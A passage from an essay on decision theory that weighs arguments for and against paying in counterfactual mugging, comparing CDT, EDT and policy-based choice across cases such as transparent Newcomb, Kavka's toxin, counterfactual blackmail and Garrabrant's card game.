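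Drescher's transparent boxes have the same structure with less at stake emotionally. The set-up is Newcomb's, except that the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose that she makes a mistake 1% of the time. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing, for an expected value of $990,000. An agent that always takes both gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.01, for an expected value of $11,000. (The agent can add $10 to the first figure by taking both boxes whenever the second is empty.)

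An agent that sees two full boxes still gets $1,000 more by taking both, and CDT and EDT both recommend that. The problem includes a 1% error rate so that EDT can evaluate taking both boxes. A participant in the discussion of *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* explained that an agent that sees a full box and trusts the predictor completely must assign zero probability to taking both, and EDT can't evaluate an action with zero probability. Policy choice recommends leaving the $1,000, even though the agent can see the million.

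Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's. The match is exact if the agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. The possible payoffs are then $1,000,000, $1,001,000 and $1,000, and subtracting $1,001,000 from each gives the hitchhiker's losses of $1,000 for paying, nothing for keeping the money and $1,000,000 for dying. Even so, the most common view among philosophers is that one should take both boxes, while many people think that one should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from the framing, since one story draws attention to money left in a box and the other to death in a desert. A hitchhiker who didn't pay would also be betraying someone who saved her life.

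That last difference may be more than framing. Someone can pay the driver because they think promises bind and gratitude is owed, without accepting anything about policies. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that almost everyone who takes one transparent box leaves with $1 million and that most people who take both leave with $1,000, but he still holds that taking both is the rational choice. On his view, the one-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them more, and each of them threw away $1,000.

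CDT and EDT might also recommend taking one box if the agent can't be sure whether it is real or simulated. The predictor might forecast the agent's choice by simulating it in front of two full boxes. An agent that sees two full boxes could then be the simulation, and if it is, taking one box would cause the predictor to fill the real box. According to *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, even a small probability of being simulated would be enough to favor one box, because the possible gain is so much larger than the $1,000. Like the absent-minded driver, such an agent really wouldn't know its situation, whereas the usual verdicts assume that the agent knows it is real.

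In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, the reward depends on an intention instead of a predicted action. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you know whether you have been paid, and drinking can only make you ill, so you shouldn't drink according to both CDT and EDT. You can foresee this at midnight, and Kavka argued that you can't simply decide to intend something that you will have no reason to do.

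The best policy, if it were possible, would be to sincerely intend to drink the toxin and then change your mind after breakfast, because you would get the million and keep your health. Policy choice therefore recommends drinking only if nobody can form the intention without carrying it out. Similarly, the hitchhiker might promise sincerely and then break the promise in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that she knows what she will do when she gets there. Counterfactual mugging doesn't need such an assumption, because Omega responds to what the agent would actually do after heads, whatever the agent had meant to do.

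### When the agent's own branch only loses

In the hitchhiker's problem and the transparent boxes problem, the policy changes how likely the agent is to end up in the good situation, which breaks the condition that the policy must not change the prior probabilities. Counterfactual mugging, with its fair coin, meets that condition but violates separability.

*Embedded Agency* describes a card game, devised by Scott Garrabrant, that has this structure without a predictor who asks for money. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability *p* that the card is high. He loses *p*² dollars if it is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by announcing what he believes. Alice loses *p*² dollars in either case, so she wants Bob to think the card is low. They play once. Bob is in another room and can't see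 Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

Alice looks at her card and it is low. If she shows it, Bob announces 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she would hide any card, he announces 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. CDT and EDT both tell her to show the card. However, if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so whenever her card is high he will announce 1 and she will lose a dollar.

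| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Show low cards only | nothing | $1 | 50 cents |

Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to never showing her card. If she shows low cards with probability *r*, Bob puts the probability that a hidden card is high at 1/(2 − *r*), and her expected loss is 1/(4 − 2*r*) dollars, which rises steadily from 25 cents at *r* = 0 to 50 cents at *r* = 1. Bob's estimates have to average 1/2 over many deals, however Alice plays. Her loss is the square of his estimate, and since the average estimate is fixed, the average square is smallest when the estimate never varies, which happens when Bob learns nothing from her behaviour.

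When Alice holds a low card, she is in the position of the agent after heads. She knows the outcome, and hiding the card costs her 25 cents. A policy of hiding low cards helps her only when her card is high. *Embedded Agency* describes the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and that seems right about the structure, although the stakes are less lopsided. Alice gives up 25 cents to save 75 in the other branch, whereas Nesov's agent gives up $100 to gain $10,000 in the other branch. Alice also knows the rules before the deal, so she could have committed in advance if the game had allowed it.

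The game avoids a common complaint about Nesov's problem, that a being who turns up with a story about a coin and asks for money must be playing a trick. Here the player creates the difficulty herself by wanting to keep a secret, and LessWrong's reference page on *Counterfactual Mugging* reports that Garrabrant preferred his version for this reason. In ordinary life, someone who declines to answer a question only when the answer is embarrassing reveals the answer by declining. A person who values privacy therefore has to decline some harmless questions too, and accept the minor drawback of seeming evasive when there was nothing to hide.

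Counterfactual blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), reverses the advice to pay in counterfactual mugging. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who has obtained its source code can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each. If he releases it, the crash will happen unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

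Suppose the agent learns that the virus is out. An agent that follows CDT or EDT will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse would never have received the demand. An agent that chooses by policy therefore refuses, even after it has seen that the virus is out. Policy choice does not always favor paying predictors, and here it protects the agent from one.

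With a perfect predictor, the advice to refuse is odd because it concerns a situation that no refuser ever faces. Yudkowsky and Soares remove the oddity in a similar case, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. Payers always receive the threat and lose $1,000. Refusers lose $1,000,000 × *e* on average, so refusing is the better policy only when *e* is below 0.1%. It is better at an error rate of 0.09%, where a refuser's expected loss is $900, but not at 0.11%, where it is $1,100. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the victim loses $150 million by refusing the threat or $100 million by paying, so refusing would remain the better policy until the researcher misjudged two refusers in three.

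A refuser may still receive the threat if the blackmailer makes one of these rare mistakes. Her policy has spared her in nearly every other branch, but in this one refusing will cost her $1,000,000, while paying would cost $1,000. Her position is as hard as that of the agent after heads, and she is giving up far more money.

### Where the benefit arrives

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside cases from mixed-upside cases. In an all-upside case, an agent that reasons from its earlier point of view does better in the situation it actually finds itself in. In a mixed-upside case, the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes are real. LessWrong's reference page places Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker in the first group and counterfactual mugging in the second.

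The first comment on Demski's post challenged this way of putting it. The commenter argued that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. Counterfactual mugging is special because the agent after heads exists whether or not it pays, while in the other kind of case an agent that chose differently would not be in its present situation at all. The objection has some force, since an agent looking at two full boxes doesn't become richer by leaving $1,000 behind, and the million doesn't vanish if it takes both. The reply accepted the point and restated the distinction as one between all-upside commitments, which are definitely an improvement, and mixed-upside commitments, which are gambles that can turn out badly.

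This restatement fits the problems best when the predictor is perfect. With a 1% error rate, committing to take only one transparent box is also a gamble, because a two-boxer whom the predictor misjudges gets $1,001,000. But an agent that sees two full boxes and is going to take only one can tell that it has not lost that gamble. The predictor predicted its choice correctly, and an equally accurate prediction about a two-boxer would have left the second box empty. An agent that hears the coin has landed heads knows that it has lost its gamble, as do Alice when she sees a low card and a refuser who receives a blackmailer's threat by mistake.

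A person could therefore adopt the rule of sticking to a policy only when it has left them better off than the alternative would have with the same luck. Someone with this rule pays the driver and leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box, but keeps the $100 when Omega asks for it. The rule may not be the right one, but it is coherent. Demski thinks it quite possible to construct decision theories that handle the all-upside cases without also handling the mixed ones, but doubts that any natural theory would handle only the mixed ones. An argument that relies on the hitchhiker's rescue or the million in the box therefore cannot by itself show that anyone should pay Omega.

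Counterfactual mugging and the card game isolate the issue because they remove every benefit of this kind. The agent can't say that the policy saved its life or made it rich, since in its own branch the policy has only cost it money. The sole remaining consideration in favour of paying is the value that the policy had in branches the agent now knows are not actual. That value also depends on how much weight those branches get, which is why Demski calls the claim of higher expected value in such cases "quite subjective". Nothing the agent can observe after heads would correct a mistaken prior. (The symmetric version of the mugging, in which the predictor asks for payment however the coin lands, puts a gain back into the actual branch.)

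The verdicts below assume that the agent knows it is not a simulation and that the policy in question is the one that policy choice recommends.

| Case | Does the agent know the outcome? | Does the policy benefit the agent's actual branch? | CDT | EDT | Policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes, unless the predictor errs | Take both boxes | Take the closed box | Take the closed box |
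| Absent-minded driver | No | On average, within a single trip | Continue with probability 2/3, on Aumann and colleagues' analysis | Depends on how the driver estimates where he is | Continue with probability 2/3 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Yes | Yes | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Yes | Yes | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Leave the $1,000 |
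| Kavka's toxin, after the money arrives | Yes | Yes | Don't drink | Don't drink | Drink, if intending requires it |
| Counterfactual blackmail, after the threat | Yes | No; a refuser is there only if the predictor errs | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Card game, with a low card | Yes | No | Show the card | Show the card | Hide the card |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

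## The argument from the earlier point of view

Once the agent has seen heads, nothing favours paying except the value that the policy had before the toss. The main argument for paying takes that value to be enough:

1. By the agent's prior, a policy of paying after heads has a higher expected utility than a policy of refusing.
2. A rational agent carries out the policy that has the highest expected utility by its prior, whatever it has observed since.
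3. So a rational agent that has seen heads pays the $100.

Refusers can accept premise 1, which only compares $4,950 with $0, so the dispute is about premise 2. In a separable problem, following premise 2 leads to the same actions as conditioning, which already yields the best policy. Premise 2's good record in ordinary decisions is therefore no evidence for it. The rival premise, that a rational agent takes the action with the highest posterior expected utility, has exactly the same record.

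Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, asks why someone who doesn't already decide this way might start. Taking the updateless option means, roughly, doing something that is bad by the agent's current judgment, so Stastny discusses four reasons that don't presuppose the updateless standard. An agent might bind itself in advance to a general policy. It might care about what happens in branches other than its own. It might suspect that it is a simulation run by the predictor, which would give even an agent that rejects premise 2 a reason to pay. Or it might turn to updateless choice because every rival theory looks worse.

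### Changing one's mind after heads

The most direct support for premise 2 is dynamic consistency, which means that an agent's later choices match the plan it judged best earlier. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* introduces the theory as a fix for dynamic inconsistency and starts with a common human example. A hyperbolic discounter may value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but value $100 in a year much less than $200 in a year and a week. He plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the smaller one when the year is nearly over. Similarly, an agent that follows CDT or EDT and hears about Omega's game early enough would agree beforehand to pay, but refuse when the time came.

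The obvious objection is that the agent has learned how the coin landed, whereas the discounter has learned nothing in the meantime. People often revise their plans when they learn something new. If someone sets out for a shop and turns back because she hears it is closed, nobody would call her inconsistent.

Defenders of premise 2 can answer that a complete plan already allows for the news. The shopper's full plan was to go if the shop was open and stay at home if it was closed, so she carries it out by turning back. The policy of paying also covers heads explicitly, so the news that the coin landed heads can't alone explain why the refuser departs from it.

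The refuser has a better explanation, though. The shopper decided what to do about a closed shop by considering what would be best if the shop were closed. But nobody would plan to pay after heads by considering what would be best after heads. The plan includes paying after heads only because of the benefit if the coin lands tails, so once the agent knows it didn't land tails, the reason for paying is gone. The refuser departs from its earlier plan, but it never holds two conflicting judgements at the same time. Whether the departure is a fault depends on whether the earlier ranking of policies still has authority, which premise 2 was supposed to settle.

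This kind of consistency also requires much more than paying Omega $100. In an example on LessWrong's page, Alice has threatened to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. According to standard game theory, she should let it go because revenge can now only add to her loss. The theory also rules out any equilibrium that depends on her taking revenge. An updateless Alice carries out the threat, provided that Bob was unlikely enough to steal from someone who would. Suppose a theft costs her $50 and revenge costs her $1,000. If Bob would rob a forgiving Alice nine times in ten and a vengeful Alice once in a hundred, a policy of forgiveness costs her $45 on average and a policy of revenge costs her $10.50. Anyone who adopts premise 2 has to endorse her revenge even when Bob does steal and she spends $1,000 over a lost $50.

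### Planning around a refusal

Suppose the agent learns of the game in advance and knows that it will be inclined to refuse after heads. It can plan in two ways. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices, takes them as given and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. A resolute chooser, as the philosopher Edward McClennen described it in 1990, adopts the best overall plan and sticks to it.

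If no binding contract is available, the sophisticated chooser foresees that it would refuse to pay, so it expects $0 from the game, while the resolute chooser expects $4,950. If a lawyer will draw up a binding contract for $500, the sophisticated chooser buys it and expects $4,450. The resolute chooser doesn't need the contract and still expects $4,950. Resolution is therefore worth having by the standard that both choosers apply before the toss.

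The difficulty comes after heads, when the resolute chooser has to hand over $100 and its reason is that this was the plan. The sophisticated chooser can say that it made the best choice available each time. It rejected the plan of paying because, given how it decides, it would never have carried that plan out. The resolute chooser can reply that what it does after heads is up to it, and that it is odd to treat a forecast of one's own weakness as something outside one's control. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that paying would be right but expects to fail, though it has less force against someone who expects to refuse because refusing will then be right.

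Resolute choice also requires the agent to have adopted a plan earlier. Nesov's agent learns about the game and the result of the toss at the same time, so it has no earlier plan to follow.

### Whether the situation is to blame

A refuser may admit that it does badly but deny that it is at fault. The best-known defence of this kind concerns a different puzzle. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first of them half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, and finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, a loss she values at 10. Taking any given piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite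 one. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and kept her place in the garden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, hold that Eve's trouble does not count against standard decision theory, because her problem is that she cannot bind herself. They argue that some situations "exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, likewise found that agents in such cases are open to a money pump, a series of trades that drains their wealth, although their preferences show no obvious defect. An agent that refuses Omega could offer the same excuse, saying that it would have signed a contract if someone had offered one in time and that it is poorer in expectation only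 because nobody did.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the excuse by comparing it with a defence of CDT in the Death in Damascus problem. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city she predicted he would choose. As soon as he settles on one city, CDT favours the other. Some defenders of CDT point out that this instability tends to go away if he can leave the choice to a chance device. But a device whose outcome Death can't predict gives him an even chance of survival, where before he had almost none, so he faces a different problem. Giving Eve the power to bind herself also changes her problem, so saying that she would have been all right with that power only tells us about a different situation.

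Meacham grants that the excuse would work if every decision rule led an unbound Eve to disaster, since nobody can blame a rule for failing to do the impossible. He then describes a rule that doesn't. Let *f* be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and let *s* be a way things might be. The value of the strategy is

value of *f* = sum over all *s* of P₀(*s* : *f*) × *u*₀(*s*),

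where *u*₀ gives the agent's initial utilities and P₀(*s* : *f*) is its initial probability for *s* on the supposition that it follows *f*. An evidential version of the rule treats the supposition as evidence, and a causal version asks what following *f* would bring about. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. Its followers do what they would have bound themselves to do, and they need no willpower, foresight or earlier resolution. It is premise 2 turned into a rule, and it applies to an agent that has never made a plan.

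Several people complained to Meacham that an agent should do what is reasonable given the probabilities it has now. He finds the complaint hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means whatever standard theory prescribes, the complaint assumes that standard theory is right. If it means whatever cohesive theory prescribes, an agent that follows cohesive theory is already acting reasonably given its current probabilities. The agent also doesn't ignore what it has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different beliefs. He thinks cohesive theory is justified because its advice agrees with intuition better than standard theory's does.

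That is a fair test, but the rule passes it much more easily in Eve's case than it would in Omega's. Eve's piecemeal choices leave her worse off in the only course of events there is, and she can foresee this, whereas an agent that refuses to pay Omega after heads keeps its $100. Someone who thinks a good rule should keep Eve in the garden has a reason to look beyond standard theory, but might prefer a rule that keeps her there and still has the agent refuse Omega.

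### Good dispositions and bad acts

Yudkowsky wanted an agent to pay partly because it is better to be the kind of agent that pays. Nobody denies this on the usual reading of "better", but Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for doubting that it makes paying rational. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational, even though it is useful that he does it. In the same way, it could be rational to turn oneself into an agent that pays and irrational to pay.

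Defenders of paying distinguish the payer's disposition from the drug. The drug makes a man do all kinds of foolish things, one of which happens to help him, while the payer's disposition is a way of reasoning about decisions that produces only the helpful act. They ask by what standard this reasoning is irrational if it brings better results. A belief can be useful and still false, as it would be if a rich eccentric rewarded people for believing that the earth is flat, but defenders hold that a decision can be judged only by its results. The refuser can accept all of this and reply that, after heads, the result of paying is a loss of $100. Both sides judge decisions by their results, but they weigh those results with different probabilities.

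Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, pressed a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In their functional decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if the theory recommended one act or another. Schwarz imagines a person who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a very reliable blackmailer. The theory recommends that she refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because she has already received the threat and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The same objection applies to counterfactual mugging, since the agent can no longer get the $10,000 once the coin has landed heads. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

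He also questions the claim that followers of the theory end up better off. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do far better, although over a whole life a known refuser may do better because she receives fewer threats. The whole-life comparison matters to an engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent, but even then the best rule depends on the agent's environment, since someone might deliberately punish agents that use functional decision theory.

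This last possibility matters little here. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to problems in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, and Omega pays for conduct, whatever theory produced it. The comparison between people in the same position is harder to answer. Among agents that have seen heads, those that refuse to pay leave with $100 more than those that pay.

Another of Schwarz's examples challenges how much functional decision theory asks an agent to take into account. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, though he would rather exist miserably than not at all, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. So the theory tells him to have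 children, even though he will be miserable. Someone who accepts premise 2 could try to avoid this conclusion by counting only the effects of the man's own policy, not his father's. But if the two men reasoned in the same way, it is not obvious how to justify that distinction, because the predictor's forecast also matters only through its match with the agent's reasoning.

According to Schwarz, an agent can have the advantages that attract people to the theory without giving up CDT. An agent with enough pride would rather be exposed than give in to a blackmailer, so refusing already has the highest expected utility for her under CDT. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would keep CDT and make the agent care about what happens to others.

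### Keeping faith with an earlier self

The simplest objection to premise 2 is that the agent never promised anything. It would have committed itself to paying if it had known about the game, but it didn't know, and it isn't obvious why it should act as though it had made that commitment. An agent that acts this way in Newcomb's problem almost certainly gets the million, whereas in counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed heads, it only loses $100.

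Some people answer by reinterpreting updateless choice as a kind of loyalty, in which a person cooperates with her past self by doing what that self would have wanted to bind her to do. She pays Omega because she once resolved to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance, and she keeps such resolutions. People do something like this when they decide in the evening to get up early and then get up, although by morning they would rather not. The person who pays needn't claim that paying maximises anything from where she now stands, or that the tails branch is in any sense real. She can even agree with Schwarz that paying is irrational, considered as a single choice.

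This makes the payer much easier to understand, but it has two weaknesses as a defence of premise 2. First, someone I make a promise to can release me from it, so when I make a promise to myself, I seem able to release myself whenever I like. Second, the earlier self must have resolved something. If it never thought about how it would decide, there is no resolution to honour, and we can only guess what it would have resolved.

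The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and denies that an earlier self has any authority. On his view, what a person can rationally do depends only on her mental state at the time. Her past beliefs may be evidence about the world, and her past plans may save her from having to think again, but neither can make it rational to act against her present beliefs and desires. An agent that has seen heads is certain of heads and wants money, so on this view it should refuse to pay.

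Meacham has a second version of his rule that meets part of this objection, because it uses only the agent's present state. It uses the agent's current utilities and replaces its actual initial probabilities with its current estimate of what they might have been. Even an agent that has forgotten its whole past could apply it. So a theory can use only the agent's present state and still recommend paying, and Hedden's restriction on what may count doesn't rule out premise 2. A critic can still ask why an agent's present opinion about its old probabilities should guide it when it also has new ones. The appeal to loyalty offered an answer to that question, but only for agents with a past to be loyal to.

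### Rewriting oneself in time

The argument for paying that relies least on intuition starts from what CDT and EDT themselves recommend. An agent that expects to meet predictors, but doesn't know which games they will offer, can commit now to act in each game as it would commit to act if it already knew about that game. Stastny calls an agent that has done this "Son of X", where X is the theory it followed before. According to X, making this commitment as early as possible is a good action. If the agent thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of ever being asked to pay in Nesov's game, the commitment is worth about half a cent to it, so it should commit if doing so costs less than that.

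The wish to follow a different rule shows that CDT and EDT lack reflective consistency. Meacham argues this using Brian Skyrms's question of when a decision rule recommends itself. He sets aside agents that expect to update badly, to want different things later or to stray from the rule, since any rule might recommend that such agents restrict their later choices. Both theories still fail to recommend themselves. For instance, an agent that follows EDT would rather, before seeing into the transparent boxes, follow a rule of always taking only one box.

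It doesn't follow that the agent would turn itself into one that always pays. LessWrong's page shows why by supposing that the predictor scans the agent at some point and bases its forecast on the scan. Suppose that someone offers the agent a chance to commit itself after the scan, while the result of the toss is still unknown. Let *r* be its probability that the scan shows a payer. As with the offer to stay ignorant of the toss, an agent that follows CDT treats a forecast already made as fixed, so it compares

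committing: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × *r* × $10,000

declining: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × *r* × $10,000.

Committing is worth $50 less than declining whatever *r* is, so the agent declines. An agent that follows EDT puts *r* near 1 if it commits and near 0 if it declines, which makes committing worth about $4,950 more.

| When the agent may commit to paying | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Commits | Commits |
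| After the scan, before the result is known | Declines | Commits |
| After it learns that the coin landed heads | Declines | Declines |

The new agent inherits these limits. Suppose Omega asks for $100 and mentions that it made its forecast before the agent rewrote itself. Son of CDT refuses, because the rewriting can't have caused the forecast. Son of EDT can still pay, because its decision to rewrite itself was evidence of what Omega had foreseen. For an agent that starts from CDT, self-modification therefore never changes how it responds to predictions made before the modification. Meacham notes that, similarly, self-binding won't lead a follower of CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born.

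Yudkowsky called paying the only reflectively consistent choice. Son of CDT seems to be a counterexample. An agent that follows it would not choose to replace its decision procedure, but it refuses to pay if Omega made its prediction early enough.

Nesov's agent raises a further problem, because it may have had no chance to rewrite itself. Stastny describes such an agent as "born into" the problem, and concludes that becoming Son of X after Omega has asked for the money gives it no reason to pay. A defender can reply that agents exist before they meet Omega. The agent had no warning of this game, but it didn't need one to make a general commitment, and anyone who has thought seriously about decisions has had the chance to do so. That is true of many agents, including most readers of the literature on the problem. But the reply makes whether an agent should pay depend on its history. Two agents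 might both have seen heads and have the same evidence about the coin and the same desires. If only one of them adopted the general commitment before Omega made its forecast, the argument applies only to that one, whereas the conclusion in step 3 was about every rational agent.

People who design AI systems can largely ignore this limit, because they choose how a system will decide before it meets any predictor. LessWrong's page treats the question as critical for building safe artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that a dynamically inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself and self-modification is risky. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski is similarly interested in theorems about when one agent can trust another, which might help to preserve desirable properties from one AI system to another. A designer has a good reason to build an agent that pays, but that reason does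 not apply to an agent that someone else built to refuse.

### Accepting premise 2 outright

One can extend the argument to the agent that was born into the problem by accepting premise 2 directly, as part of whatever theory remains when the others have failed. Stastny sketches how someone might come to do this. This person rejects CDT because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and then rejects EDT because of a case called XOR blackmail. In that case, an honest predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. The predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay on receiving the letter. EDT recommends paying because that would indicate that you don't have termites, even though paying has no effect on whether you do. If one house in a hundred has termites, a policy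 of paying costs you an average of $990 more than a policy of refusing, and you have termites just as often. Updateless choice sensibly recommends refusing to pay, and it also recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

Stastny is more persuaded by an objection to updateful agents that concerns anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists or occupies a particular position. The absent-minded driver reasons this way when he estimates which junction he has reached. Updateful agents need a theory of how to do this, and some combinations of anthropic theory and decision theory leave them open to Dutch books. An updateless agent never has to ask where it is. One reader replied that the question can't be avoided, because anyone who forms beliefs must judge how likely she is to exist under each hypothesis.

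Even if the complaint is sound, it supports paying only indirectly. An agent who has seen the coin land heads knows where it is and has no anthropic puzzle to solve, so the instruction to pay follows only from a theory adopted for its success in other cases. Someone who is confident that the agent should refuse can count that instruction against the theory and look for another that handles the termite and driver cases without requiring payment here.

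### How much the other branch counts

We can also drop premise 2 and locate the disagreement in what agents care about. An updateful agent multiplies the tails payoff by zero after seeing heads. We normally describe this as a change in its probabilities, but we could instead say that its probabilities for the two branches stay at 0.5 and that it has stopped caring about the branch it isn't in. Both descriptions yield the same choices, because only the product of probability and utility affects a decision. On the second description, updating is a form of indifference to other branches, and an agent that isn't indifferent has a reason to pay.

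Payers can use this to accuse refusers of fickleness. Before the toss, the refuser cared about both branches in proportion to their probability. Now it cares about only one, though learning a fact is not supposed to change what anyone ultimately wants. The refuser will reply that its wants haven't changed. It has only ever cared about what actually happens, and before the toss it had to spread that concern over two branches because it didn't know which was actual. This seems a coherent thing to want, and nothing in the agent's choices could show that it had wanted something else.

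An agent can care about the branch that did not occur to varying degrees, and updating fully and not updating at all are the two extremes. Suppose that, after heads, the agent gives a dollar in the tails branch a fraction *w* of the weight it gives a dollar in its own, where *w* is 1 for a fully updateless agent and 0 for a fully updateful one. Since the coin was fair, paying is worth −100 + 10,000*w*. The agent should therefore pay if *w* exceeds 0.01, which is the loss in its own branch divided by the gain in the other.

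| Case | Loss in own branch | Gain in other branch | Give it up if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, Yudkowsky's stakes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Counterfactual mugging, Nesov's stakes | $100 | $10,000 | 0.01 |
| Alice hiding a low card from Bob | 25 cents | 75 cents | 0.33 |
| Counterfactual mugging with a reward of $101 | $100 | $101 | 0.99 |

Nesov's stakes therefore make a poor test of premise 2. Anyone who cares even slightly about the other branch will pay, and may mistake that slight concern for agreement with the whole argument. Cutting the reward to $101 distinguishes the two. A policy of paying is still worth 50 cents before the toss, so premise 2 still requires it, but an agent that cares half as much about the other branch as about its own will keep its $100.

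The appeal to caring has one clear advantage over self-modification because it can work for an agent born into the problem. Stastny adds that the agent must be confident enough that there really is a world in which it was born into the other branch. Nesov tried to exclude such a world with his stipulation about the coin, and if the agent believes in one, what it cares about is arguably no longer merely counterfactual. In any case, the appeal doesn't work for an orthodox follower of CDT, because however much the agent cares about the tails branch, its payment doesn't cause anything to happen there.

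It is hard to explain why someone who doesn't believe in other worlds should care about a payment that nobody will ever receive. It is equally hard to argue that they shouldn't, since decision theorists don't usually tell agents what to want. A person might care fully about the welfare of strangers in every branch, but not at all about her own comfort in branches she isn't in. She would pay Omega if the $10,000 would have gone to famine relief, and refuse if it would have gone to her.

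## Arguments for paying that do not set the observation aside

The arguments for paying examined so far either give weight to a branch that the agent knows did not occur or rely on a commitment made beforehand. Two others are meant to start from what the agent knows after hearing the result. The first changes the game so that the agent receives the reward in its own branch. The second is that an agent told "heads" may not know how the coin landed.

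### A demand on both sides of the coin

In the symmetric mugging, also called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega tosses a fair coin, announces the result, and asks the agent for $100 whether the coin landed heads or tails. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the toss |
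|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay after heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Here the two players are the same agent in two branches, heads and tails. Refusing in either branch leaves the agent $100 richer, whatever it would have done in the other, but an agent that refuses in both ends up $9,900 poorer than one that pays in both.

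In the symmetric game, always paying beats always refusing by $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so the comparison is the same under the prior and the posterior probability of heads. A refuser who is asked to pay in Nesov's game can point out that it leaves with $100 more than any payer who saw the same result, but a refuser in the symmetric game has no such defense.

This is a counterexample to the principle, which many refusers rely on, that an agent should consider only the possibilities that fit what it knows. An agent that follows the principle after heads ignores tails, treats its own response to tails as settled, and saves $100 by refusing. It would reason the same way after tails, so however the coin lands, it gets nothing from a game that could have guaranteed it $9,900. However, the agent goes wrong here by both holding the result of the toss fixed and treating its two responses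 as independent. It could avoid the loss by dropping only the second assumption.

### Paying as ordinary evidence

By the time the agent hears "heads", Omega has already predicted what it would have done after tails. That prediction is a fact about the agent's own branch, and the agent's choice is evidence about it. Let *r*₁ be the probability that the agent would have paid after tails, given that it pays now, and *r*₀ the same probability given that it refuses. If Omega predicts perfectly, EDT values the options at

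paying: −100 + 10,000 × *r*₁

refusing: 10,000 × *r*₀.

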